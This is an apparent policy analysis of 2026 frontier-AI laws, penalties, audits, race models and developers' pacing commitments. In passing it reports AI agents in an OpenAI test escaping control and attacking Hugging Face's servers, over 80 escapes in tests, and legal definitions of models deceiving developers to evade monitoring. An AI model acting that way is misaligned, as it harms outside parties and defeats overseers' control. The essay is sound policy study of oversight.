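The European Union's AI Act has the strongest sanction of the laws now in force. Article 55 applies to the most capable general-purpose models. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations is in this group. Developers must test these models, reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

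Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. For a fast-growing company, the 3% cap is a smaller share of current turnover. If sales triple in a year, 3% of last year's turnover is only 1% of this year's.

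California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) was the first American law of this kind. Governor Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state. The California Legislature's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025) allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation and covers a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework".

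New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the ban, cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, and brought the law close to California's.

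Illinois then went further than both by requiring annual independent audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. The bill's engrossed text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts most duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue.

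| Law | How outsiders can learn of a breach | Largest penalty | Enforcer | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Incident reports; the Commission can demand documents and test models | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Incident reports within 15 days; whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | Attorney general | January 2026 |
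| New York RAISE Act | Incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney general | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Incident reports within 72 hours; annual audits; whistleblowers | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney general | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 |

The state penalties are very small for a company like Anthropic, which takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. Legislators cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million before passing the bill, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have set penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

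The state laws usefully attach a penalty to promises that used to be voluntary. But each developer still writes its own framework and can rewrite it. In Illinois, a developer that makes a major change will have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic removed its pledge to pause in February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force. Even if the pledge had been part of the company's official framework, SB 53 would not have prevented its removal, because the law penalizes a developer for breaking its framework, not for weakening it.

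### What counts as an incident

The duty to report is narrower than it looks. Under the Illinois text, losing control of a model or having its weights stolen is a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the threshold for that is as high as California's. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 probably met none of these conditions.

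The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. It applies only outside tests designed to provoke that behavior, and only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents were in a test of cyberattack skills, so lawyers could argue for months about whether the exception for tests applied. California also narrowed some categories to incidents that cause harm. A law meant to give early warning should cover near misses, so that reports arrive before someone dies.

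Illinois developers must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has occurred. This deadline would have changed nothing, because OpenAI told the public a day after it connected the attack with its own models. Large developers will also have to send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. That duty might have helped more, since it at least covers research models that no customer ever sees.

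Whistleblowers can fill some of the gaps. The Illinois law forbids developers from punishing certain safety staff who tell the state, a federal authority or a suitable colleague about a violation or a serious danger. California lets employees sue over retaliation, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. But the Illinois law does not include outside evaluators among the people staff can report to, so an engineer who told METR about an ignored alarm would have less protection than one who told the attorney general.

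### Who checks, and who enforces

The Illinois audit has several good terms. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The company must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. A partnership like Accenture's with Anthropic might count as a financial interest, but the text doesn't define that phrase.

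The company still chooses and pays its auditor, whereas California's expert panel proposed that the state assign one. The auditor mainly checks whether the company has followed the law and its own framework, so a company can make the audit easier by setting itself low standards, as under the White House accord.

California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate auditors but do not require audits. SB 813 requires a state agency to create, by January 1, 2028, a process for recognizing expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit that followed a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

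AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and from that date bans unregistered people from selling or conducting audits of compliance with state law. The state can remove an auditor who breaks the rules or refer the case to the attorney general, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for twelve months after auditing it. The final version forbids them to seek or accept such a job only while taking part in the audit. An auditor could therefore give a developer a lenient report and apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

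Attorneys general are mostly responsible for enforcing the state laws, and they have few staff compared with a developer. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, planned to hire an AI expert and some "investigative technologists". Although Bonta sued OpenAI, a state also has a reason to go easy on companies its budget depends on. AI companies attracted $366 billion in venture capital to California in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to a report cited by the Los Angeles Times. The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

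### Two bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act would add much larger penalties. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026. The duties grow with the size of the company, measured over the preceding three years:

| Developer | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
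| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a framework; pass through an annual audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

A violation could cost up to $1 million per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A three-month breach could therefore cost about 90 times the current Californian maximum. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time and would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Under the bill, defying an emergency shutdown order could bring penalties of up to $10 million per day.

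The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also has a better definition of an incident than the states do, because it counts any loss of control over a frontier model, whether or not anyone is hurt. The bill gives verifiers a strong reason to be candid, too. The government would revoke a verifier's license if a model it had checked turned out to lack acceptable protection, unless the verifier showed that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out.

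The weakest part is the standard verifiers would apply, which is whether a developer's safeguards are "adequate to ensure that the anticipated benefits" of a model outweigh its catastrophic risk. Reasonable people could disagree by a factor of a thousand about either the benefits or the risk, and a developer that expects its model to cure diseases could justify almost any risk.

The American AI Security Act would instead have the government examine models before their release. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on November 10. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to covered models and information about their training and safety tests. The agency would have 30 days to look for abilities useful in cyberattacks or in chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and could extend the review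 by another 30. Developers could generally release a model only if they followed the agency's recommendations.

However, if the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. This protects companies from endless delay, but a shortage of examiners could then weaken the rule even if the law stayed the same. The review is also a condition of release, so it would not have covered the research models that attacked Hugging Face from inside a test.

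Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. The American AI Security Act was with two House committees. Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her new version would require developers to disclose more about AI systems that help build their successors. Unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress meets in January, so the sponsors will probably have to introduce both again, with Democrats in control of both chambers.

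### How large a fine would have to be

An illustrative example shows how hard it is for a fine alone to stop an early release. Suppose a developer can gain $2 billion by selling a model before its safeguards are ready. Its turnover is $60 billion and the maximum fine is 3%, or $1.8 billion. The chance that a regulator detects the breach and imposes the full fine is 30%. The expected penalty is then

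0.30 × $1.8 billion = $540 million

Ignoring any loss of trust, the company comes out $1.46 billion ahead on average by breaking the rule.

| Change | Chance of punishment | Cost if punished | Expected penalty | Does it exceed the $2 billion gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | $1.8 billion | $0.54 billion | No |
| Perfect detection | 100% | $1.8 billion | $1.8 billion | No |
| Fine of 12% of turnover | 30% | $7.2 billion | $2.16 billion | Yes |
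| Detection and fine both doubled | 60% | $3.6 billion | $2.16 billion | Yes |
| Original fine plus surrender of the gain | 30% | $3.8 billion | $1.14 billion | No |

Better detection alone cannot solve the problem, because the fine is smaller than the gain and the company would profit even if punishment were certain. If the penalty also takes away the profit, a company that keeps its gain seven times out of ten still comes out ahead on average. The chance of punishment would have to rise above about 53% to change that. Delay weakens all of these penalties. If the case takes four years and the company values money at 10% a year, a fine of $1.8 billion costs it only about $1.23 billion in today's terms.

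On these figures, the state laws' penalties look far too small to deter a developer from breaking the rules. A 30% chance of a $1 million penalty costs the developer $300,000 on average, and the gain is more than 6,000 times as large. The laws may still improve reporting, because publishing a document or sending in an incident report costs so little that a small fine can be enough to make a company comply.

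A power to block the release changes the company's choice much more. A developer can't secretly sell a model to millions of customers, so it would almost certainly be punished for defying the block, and a court could stop the sales before they brought in much of the $2 billion. But the developer could use the model internally, where a breach is far easier to hide.

Blocking a safe model has a cost. If a month's delay costs a developer $450 million, as in the earlier estimate for Anthropic, delaying ten models by a month each costs $4.5 billion. The reviews would have to prevent at least that much harm to be worthwhile. The regulator could reduce the cost by starting its review while the company is still doing its own tests.

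### How visible compliance can hide a lack of progress

Even a well-enforced rule may reward the wrong behavior. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) uses a mathematical model to explain why companies might produce ever more safety documents without making their products much safer.

In the model, an AI developer sells a system to a business customer. The developer chooses how easy the system is to examine ("auditability") and how much to do to reduce harm ("mitigation"). The customer buys only if auditability reaches a required minimum, and then decides how closely to monitor the system. When harm occurs, a regulator can punish the developer only if there is enough evidence.

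The developer provides exactly the minimum auditability, because anything more would cost money and give the regulator more evidence to use against it. Evidence of a problem is valuable to a customer who can easily switch to another supplier, because the customer can threaten to leave. If switching is expensive, that threat isn't credible, so the customer monitors less. There is then less evidence, the expected penalty falls, and the developer does less to prevent harm, even though its paperwork looks the same.

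Burnat and Davidson call this outcome proxy compliance. The developer's choice of mitigation, up to the point where no harm remains, is

*mitigation* = (*penalty* ÷ *cost of mitigation*) × (*exposure through ordinary evidence* + *exposure through independent audits*)

Ordinary evidence comes from the developer's own records and the customer's monitoring. In the worked example, the chance of harm is 60% if the developer does nothing.

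| Setting | Switching cost | Independent audit exposure | Customer's monitoring | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers locked in, no independent audits | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 37% |
| Easier switching only | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 27% |
| Easier switching and audits | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

In this model, raising the required minimum reduces harm if nothing else changes, because it produces more evidence. But if customers also become more dependent, safety can get worse even as visible compliance rises. For example, if the minimum rises from 0.2 to 0.25 while the switching cost rises from 1 to 9, disclosure improves by a quarter but the chance of harm increases from 27% to about 34%.

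The audits alone account for the result in the table's last row, so the combined reform isn't necessary to eliminate harm. In the example, an audit exposure of about 0.42 is enough at any switching cost. Mandatory incident reports and liability for actual harm enter the formula in much the same way, so either would also eliminate harm if it were strong enough. Liability has the advantage of not depending on evidence the developer controls, although a real court would still need proof of what caused the harm.

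These results depend heavily on simple assumptions. The customer can see how much the developer does to prevent harm, but considers only the required minimum when deciding whether to buy. If buyers paid more for safer systems, the developer would have a reason to do more. The model also includes only one developer, leaves out concern for long-term reputation, and uses illustrative numbers. Burnat and Davidson acknowledge that an audit can itself become proxy compliance if the auditor lacks independence or access. Such an audit adds almost nothing in the formula.

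Legislators have nonetheless considered rewarding visible compliance. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced that February, would have shielded developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The first version of SB 813 offered immunity for models certified by a private body, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). Both proposals would have given up liability in exchange for documents. California's final law is much better on this point because a court can consider the audit and still find the company responsible.

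### Enforcement after the harm

California's suit against OpenAI relies on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. Bonta's office writes in the complaint that OpenAI has acknowledged more than 80 cases in which agents escaped its control in tests.

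The size of the penalty will depend on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 incidents against each of the two defendants, they would owe $400,000 in total. If it counted each Californian whom OpenAI had misled, and there were a million of them, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. In an earlier case about pelvic implants, courts counted each misleading written communication as a separate violation, and Johnson & Johnson ended up owing $302 million.

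The suit may be most valuable for the court orders and evidence it could produce. A judge could require OpenAI to change how it runs dangerous tests, which would give the company a specific duty that a court could enforce. The state can also demand records and question staff under oath. The Associated Press reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of hiding the true extent of its violations, and a trial could establish whether he is right.

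Litigation is slow, however. The state sued four months after the attack, and a final judgment could take years. By then the models involved will be obsolete. A general law is also less clear than a specific one about what developers must do. OpenAI can fairly complain if it learns only from a verdict which test setups were unlawful, though it would have trouble claiming it didn't know to keep its agents out of other companies' servers.

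The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive business practices nationally, is also investigating. An official confirmed to Reuters on September 30 that the inquiry covers Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order, and breaking that order can be very expensive.

Facebook's case shows that this method can make a huge fine possible, but also that the required assessments can miss improper access to data. In 2012, the company accepted an FTC privacy order that required an outside assessment every two years. Its assessor, PwC, concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively in the two years to February 2017, even though Facebook had learned during that period that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained users' data improperly. The public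 learned the full story from journalists in 2018. The FTC then fined Facebook $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue, for breaking the order.

### Contracts, insurers and trusts

Customers, as well as governments, could enforce safety promises. A bank's contract for access to a model could require the developer to report any escaped agent within 24 hours, and to refund a year's fees if it doesn't. The duty would be definite, and the bank could sue. But the bank would still need a way to learn of an escape, and software contracts usually cap damages at a modest amount. A company that an agent attacks may also have no contract with the developer to enforce.

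OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors are contracts too. An assessor that OpenAI shut out might have a legal claim if its agreement guarantees access, but it probably wouldn't sue, because it would hope to work with OpenAI again. Contracts protect the public best when another party to them loses money if the company breaks its word.

An insurer has a financial reason to check safety because it pays for accidents. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it covered for this reason. An AI insurer could likewise require shutdown drills, send its own inspectors, and charge more after a failure. If a developer needed the insurance to borrow money or win large customers, losing it would hurt the business long before any court reached a verdict.

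The method works less well for the worst risks. Insurers had records of thousands of boilers, but there are only a few frontier developers and no record of catastrophes to base a price on. One flaw could cause claims from thousands of customers at once. Insurers also pay only up to the policy's limit, so they have little reason to care about harm beyond it. A law could require developers to carry a minimum amount of insurance, but a very rich developer might prefer to set aside its own money and avoid the inspections.

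A trust or foundation with power over the company can act earlier than an insurer. Anthropic announced in 2023 that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, would gain the right to elect a majority of the board. However, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without its consent. The OpenAI Foundation appoints the board of OpenAI's business, and the foundation's safety committee can halt a release. OpenAI accepted these arrangements in 2025 during negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who can object if the foundation abandons its mission.

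Both bodies can replace directors, which is a strong sanction. But their duty is vague, since a mission to benefit humanity doesn't specify when to stop a training run, and they are poorly placed to detect breaches because they depend on the company for most of what they know. They can also lose a confrontation despite having the formal power, as OpenAI's board did in November 2023. California has now named the OpenAI Foundation as a defendant alongside the business it oversees, which suggests that the attorney general doesn't consider the foundation a sufficient safeguard.

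### Cost, competition and conflicting rules

Industry groups argue that audits are expensive. The Business Software Alliance raised this concern about AB 1405, according to the California State Assembly. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports that a state agency estimated an earlier version of the registry would cost it $5 million to $10 million a year. These sums are small compared with the leading developers' revenue. If a thorough audit cost $20 million, that would be about 0.03% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its late-2026 pace.

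For a company with $500 million in revenue, however, the same audit would cost 4% of revenue. This is why critics worry that rules protect the largest firms from competition. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) mentions a warning about "regulatory moats" in a paper Bogen co-wrote, and notes that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act. That support could be sincere, or OpenAI could expect the rules to hurt its rivals more.

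Legislators have mostly responded by exempting smaller companies. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, says it covers "only the handful of companies" building the most powerful models, as quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The exemptions work, but they use the wrong measure. A research company that spent $20 billion on a dangerous model but had not yet sold anything would escape the audits in both the FRONTIER Act and the Illinois law. A threshold based on spending or computing power alone would cover that company without burdening ordinary startups.

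The objection about premature standards is harder to answer, since a law that requires today's tests may stay in force after those tests stop being useful. According to the California State Assembly, an earlier draft of SB 53 delayed an audit requirement until 2030 so that enough auditors could set up businesses. Illinois will start its audits in 2028, a year before California's registry must open. In those first years, auditors may have to judge companies before auditing methods are settled.

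Many useful duties don't depend on mature science. A developer can keep its security logs for five years, report every escaped agent and list all the models it is running, even if nobody agrees on how to test for deception. Legislators could make these duties binding now and leave the tests to an agency that can revise them each year. The early reports would also show which incidents are common, which would give the agency better evidence for its standards.

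Developers also complain about having to follow different rules in different states. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act promise uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork" (quoted in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. A bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general opposed an earlier federal attempt to override state AI laws (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025).

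State AI laws are fairly uniform so far. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the laws of California, New York and Illinois are similar enough to form a national standard in practice. Where they differ, a developer can usually satisfy all three by following the strictest, since a report filed within 72 hours, for example, also meets a 15-day deadline. Compliance would be much harder if one state required something that another prohibited, such as publishing a particular detail.

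A federal law could still be worth the loss of state powers if it were stronger. The FRONTIER Act's daily penalties are far larger than the states', and state attorneys general who opted in could enforce them. But if the federal government lost interest, the states could not write tougher rules. Trahan's rewritten version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, so developers would have a common minimum and states could still require more.

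## Promises that depend on what rivals do

A federal minimum standard would bind every American developer at once. Without one, executives who sincerely promised to hold back a dangerous model may wonder what keeping their word would achieve, since a rival could soon sell something similar. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes Anthropic's June 2026 argument that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" but would not create the wider deliberation that is missing.

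Rivals' behavior is a good excuse for breaking some promises but not others. If the danger comes from what buyers could do with a model, one company's restraint achieves little while others sell similar models. But if the danger comes from a company's own tests, stopping the tests reduces it regardless of what rivals do. Hugging Face would have been safer if OpenAI had stopped its evaluation on June 27, even if every other developer had carried on.

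### Two companies, one temptation

Companies A and B have each finished a model whose safeguards aren't ready. Each company can hold its model back or race to release it. The numbers are invented and show what each outcome is worth to each company.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 1, B gets 8 |
| A races | A gets 8, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

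Developer A gains 2 by racing whatever developer B does, because it gets 8 instead of 6 if B holds back and 3 instead of 1 if B races. B is in the same position, so both race and get 3 each, although both would have preferred the 6 they would get if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and in July Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to AI developers.

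A company that cares about safety may face a milder problem. If A's executives value having both models held back at 9, A no longer wants to race against a cautious rival. Its only fear is that it will hold back while B races, leaving it with 1. On these numbers, A will hold back if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Good evidence that B will hold back would then be enough, without the threat of a fine. Outsiders can't easily tell which problem a company has, because both kinds of company will say they would stop if the others did.

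A penalty works on both kinds. Suppose A and B agree to hold back, an auditor has a 50% chance of catching a breach, and a company caught in a breach pays 6. The average penalty for a breach is then 3.

| | B keeps the agreement | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the agreement | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 1, B gets 5 |
| A breaks it | A gets 5, B gets 1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

Each company now does better by keeping the agreement, whatever the other does. If the chance of detection falls to 30%, the expected penalty is 1.8, less than the 2 a company gains from a breach, and both companies race again.

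Somebody still has to go first, but this is less risky with a conditional commitment, a promise that takes effect only if stated conditions hold, such as rivals doing the same. If B refuses to sign, A isn't bound and gets 3 instead of 1. AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks developers' safety practices, recommends such promises where an action would be costly and ineffective for one company alone, and says the company should explain how it could get the assurance it needs.

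A company can promise to stop if its rivals do, expecting that they will refuse and it will never have to. The promise is more convincing if the company names the rivals that must join, specifies what they must do and lets an outsider decide whether they have done it. Otherwise the company can keep pointing to competitors that haven't agreed.

An agreement is also fragile if each company's duties depend on the others' compliance. If five companies must all comply and each is 90% likely to, the chance that all five do is about 59%. A mistaken accusation can also release the other companies from their duties. If there were a 5% chance each month of a false report ending the agreement, it would have only about a 54% chance of lasting a year. A sensible agreement would give the accused company a few days to explain itself, and would suspend the others' duties only after an auditor had confirmed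 the breach.

### Two models of a race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled a contest to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster.

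A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 minus its "enmity". With enmity of 0, it doesn't mind who wins, and with enmity of 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, each chooses

*safety* = *maximum capability* ÷ (*number of teams* × *enmity*)

or full safety if the formula gives more than 1. When maximum capability and enmity are both 1, two teams choose a safety of 0.5, and the world has an even chance of disaster. Five teams choose 0.2, which raises the chance to 80%. If two teams halve their enmity, both choose full safety.

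The result changes for the worse if everyone's capability is public. The leader then only has to be reckless enough that the runner-up doesn't find it worthwhile to overtake, which gives

*leader's safety* = *lead over the runner-up* ÷ *enmity*

again up to a limit of 1. With two teams, the average lead is one-third, so at full enmity the average chance of disaster is two-thirds. The teams were safer when they knew nothing, because a team that knows it is just behind has a strong reason to cut corners, and the leader responds in kind. This is a reason for auditors to tell rivals whether a developer has kept its promises without telling them how good its next model is.

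The model has no agreements, inspectors or penalties, so it can't show whether they would help. It also has only one decision and one winner, and the losing teams' carelessness harms nobody. In July 2026, by contrast, the harm came from AI models that were still being tested, long before anyone could have declared a winner.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) presents a later model of promises and penalties. Two companies work toward a large prize over many rounds. Unsafe work is free and faster than safe work, which costs extra. The first company to finish takes the prize, or both share it if they finish together. A company that works unsafely may have a disaster and lose everything it has gained.

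In this example, the prize is 10,000, the race lasts 100 rounds, unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, and a company that always cuts corners has a 50% risk of disaster. Ignoring the small income along the way, a company earns the following on average per round.

| | Rival is always safe | Rival is always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Company is always safe | 50 | 0 |
| Company is always unsafe | 75 | 37.5 |

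The dilemma of A and B arises here too, but only when the risk of disaster lies between 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*), where *s* is the speed of unsafe work. In this example, that range is 33% to 78%. Above it, disaster is so likely that companies choose safety without any rule. Below it, both companies do better by cutting corners, since they finish sooner and usually avoid disaster.

A regulator that punishes all unsafe work will therefore help when the risk is in the middle range but suppress useful risk-taking when it is lower. To do better, the regulator would have to know the risk in advance, and with a new technology it probably won't. Han and colleagues suggest letting companies choose whether to commit. Companies that don't may cut corners without punishment, but a company that commits and then cheats is slowed down, either by its partner, which loses some speed by doing so, or by an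 outside institution.

Companies in the model tend to copy whatever strategy is earning the most. Under one strategy, a conditional commitment, a company works safely with a partner that also commits and unsafely otherwise. Han and colleagues find that voluntary commitments with penalties lead to good outcomes across the short races they study. In the middle range, these commitments also produce more safety than punishment alone. Voluntary commitments need some form of enforcement to achieve this.

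The result is encouraging, but its "good outcomes" are those that are good for the two racers. In the model, a disaster harms only the company that took the risk. If it also hurt people outside the race, as the attack on Hugging Face did, cutting corners would be harmless less often, and a right to stay out of the agreement would look much less attractive. The model also lets a company punish its partner for what the partner did in the previous round, but OpenAI and Anthropic can't observe each other nearly that well.

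### What the developers offered in 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic came close to making a conditional commitment. It wrote, "We expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. But "expect" makes this a forecast of its own behavior rather than a promise. Anthropic also wrote that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who adjudicates, but it left those questions to conversations it planned to organize.

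On July 28, 1,134 employees of the leading developers signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that they wanted the means to slow down if that ever became necessary. Society may need "the option to buy time", according to the letter (quoted in Reece, 2026).

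The letter committed no company to anything, but it may still have changed what the companies believed about one another. According to thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it as companies, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped with the wording. This is useful information if developers don't stop mainly because each fears being the only one to do so, but it changes nothing if each would race anyway.

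Amodei went further on September 12. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down: AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and a more capable swarm with the faults of the one that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps:

- Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, who check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
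- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The first step was the only one Anthropic committed to taking without waiting for others. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Amodei favored checkpoints for the second, where a model that reached a certain level of capability could advance only with evidence of specific safety properties.

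The replies offered more support than commitment. Altman agreed the same day and also promised evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI rents data center capacity to Anthropic, wrote "Dario is right" but, according to accounts of his reply, promised nothing. Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported independent auditors but insisted that a handful of companies must not control the technology, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and said Meta had delayed one of its own models, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Zuckerberg's reply alone would have blocked a commitment that required every frontier developer to join.

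Anthropic then took some steps on its own. In a second essay on November 30, Amodei said that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company would not use it for research on making future models more capable. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* notes that he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days in the same essay. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he presented the company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

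| Who and when | What they offered | On what condition | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | It "expects" to slow down or pause | Other leading developers verifiably do the same | Nobody yet |
| Employees, July | Nothing; they asked for tools to slow down | Slowing down becomes necessary | Nothing to check |
| Anthropic, September | Embedded evaluators | None | METR and the public |
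| Anthropic, September | Limits on the rate of progress | Other developers and governments cooperate | Embedded evaluators, if every company has them |
| Altman, September | Embedded evaluators with "employee-like access" | None | The assessors, who can describe their access |
| Anthropic, November | A 14-day wait and a six-week delay | None, but it can end them | Possibly METR, which sees how staff use models |

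The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the 14-day wait is absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he imagines that AI needs six more generations to reach a critical level once it can improve itself. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days, and the real delay would be shorter because researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months.

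The payoff table roughly predicts the gap between what Amodei recommends and what Anthropic does. A company can risk giving its rivals two weeks, but three months would use up most of the estimated four-month lead that closed models have over free ones. Small steps are still useful as invitations for rivals to do the same. If OpenAI matched the 14 days, Anthropic could offer 30 at little extra risk. By early December, though, Anthropic had not set out a schedule of matching steps for its rivals to accept or refuse.

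In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives another reason to expect imitation. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had attracted them to Anthropic. Those companies, he says, then take more interest in the practice. This "race to the top" works best for a company in the lead. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that a company that races to the front to set an example also gives others a reason to race. Both effects are plausible. Rivals are probably much more likely to imitate practices that are cheap to copy, such as publishing a risk report, than a delay that loses customers.

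### When an agreement to slow down is a cartel

The payoff table describes a price cartel just as well as a safety agreement. Two companies that agree to sell less can both earn more, but each is tempted to cheat. The table leaves out customers, who lose from a cartel.

American antitrust law exists to protect those customers. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering any justification, and an agreement to limit output is a standard example. A court could easily see a joint pause as competitors agreeing not to develop or release products.

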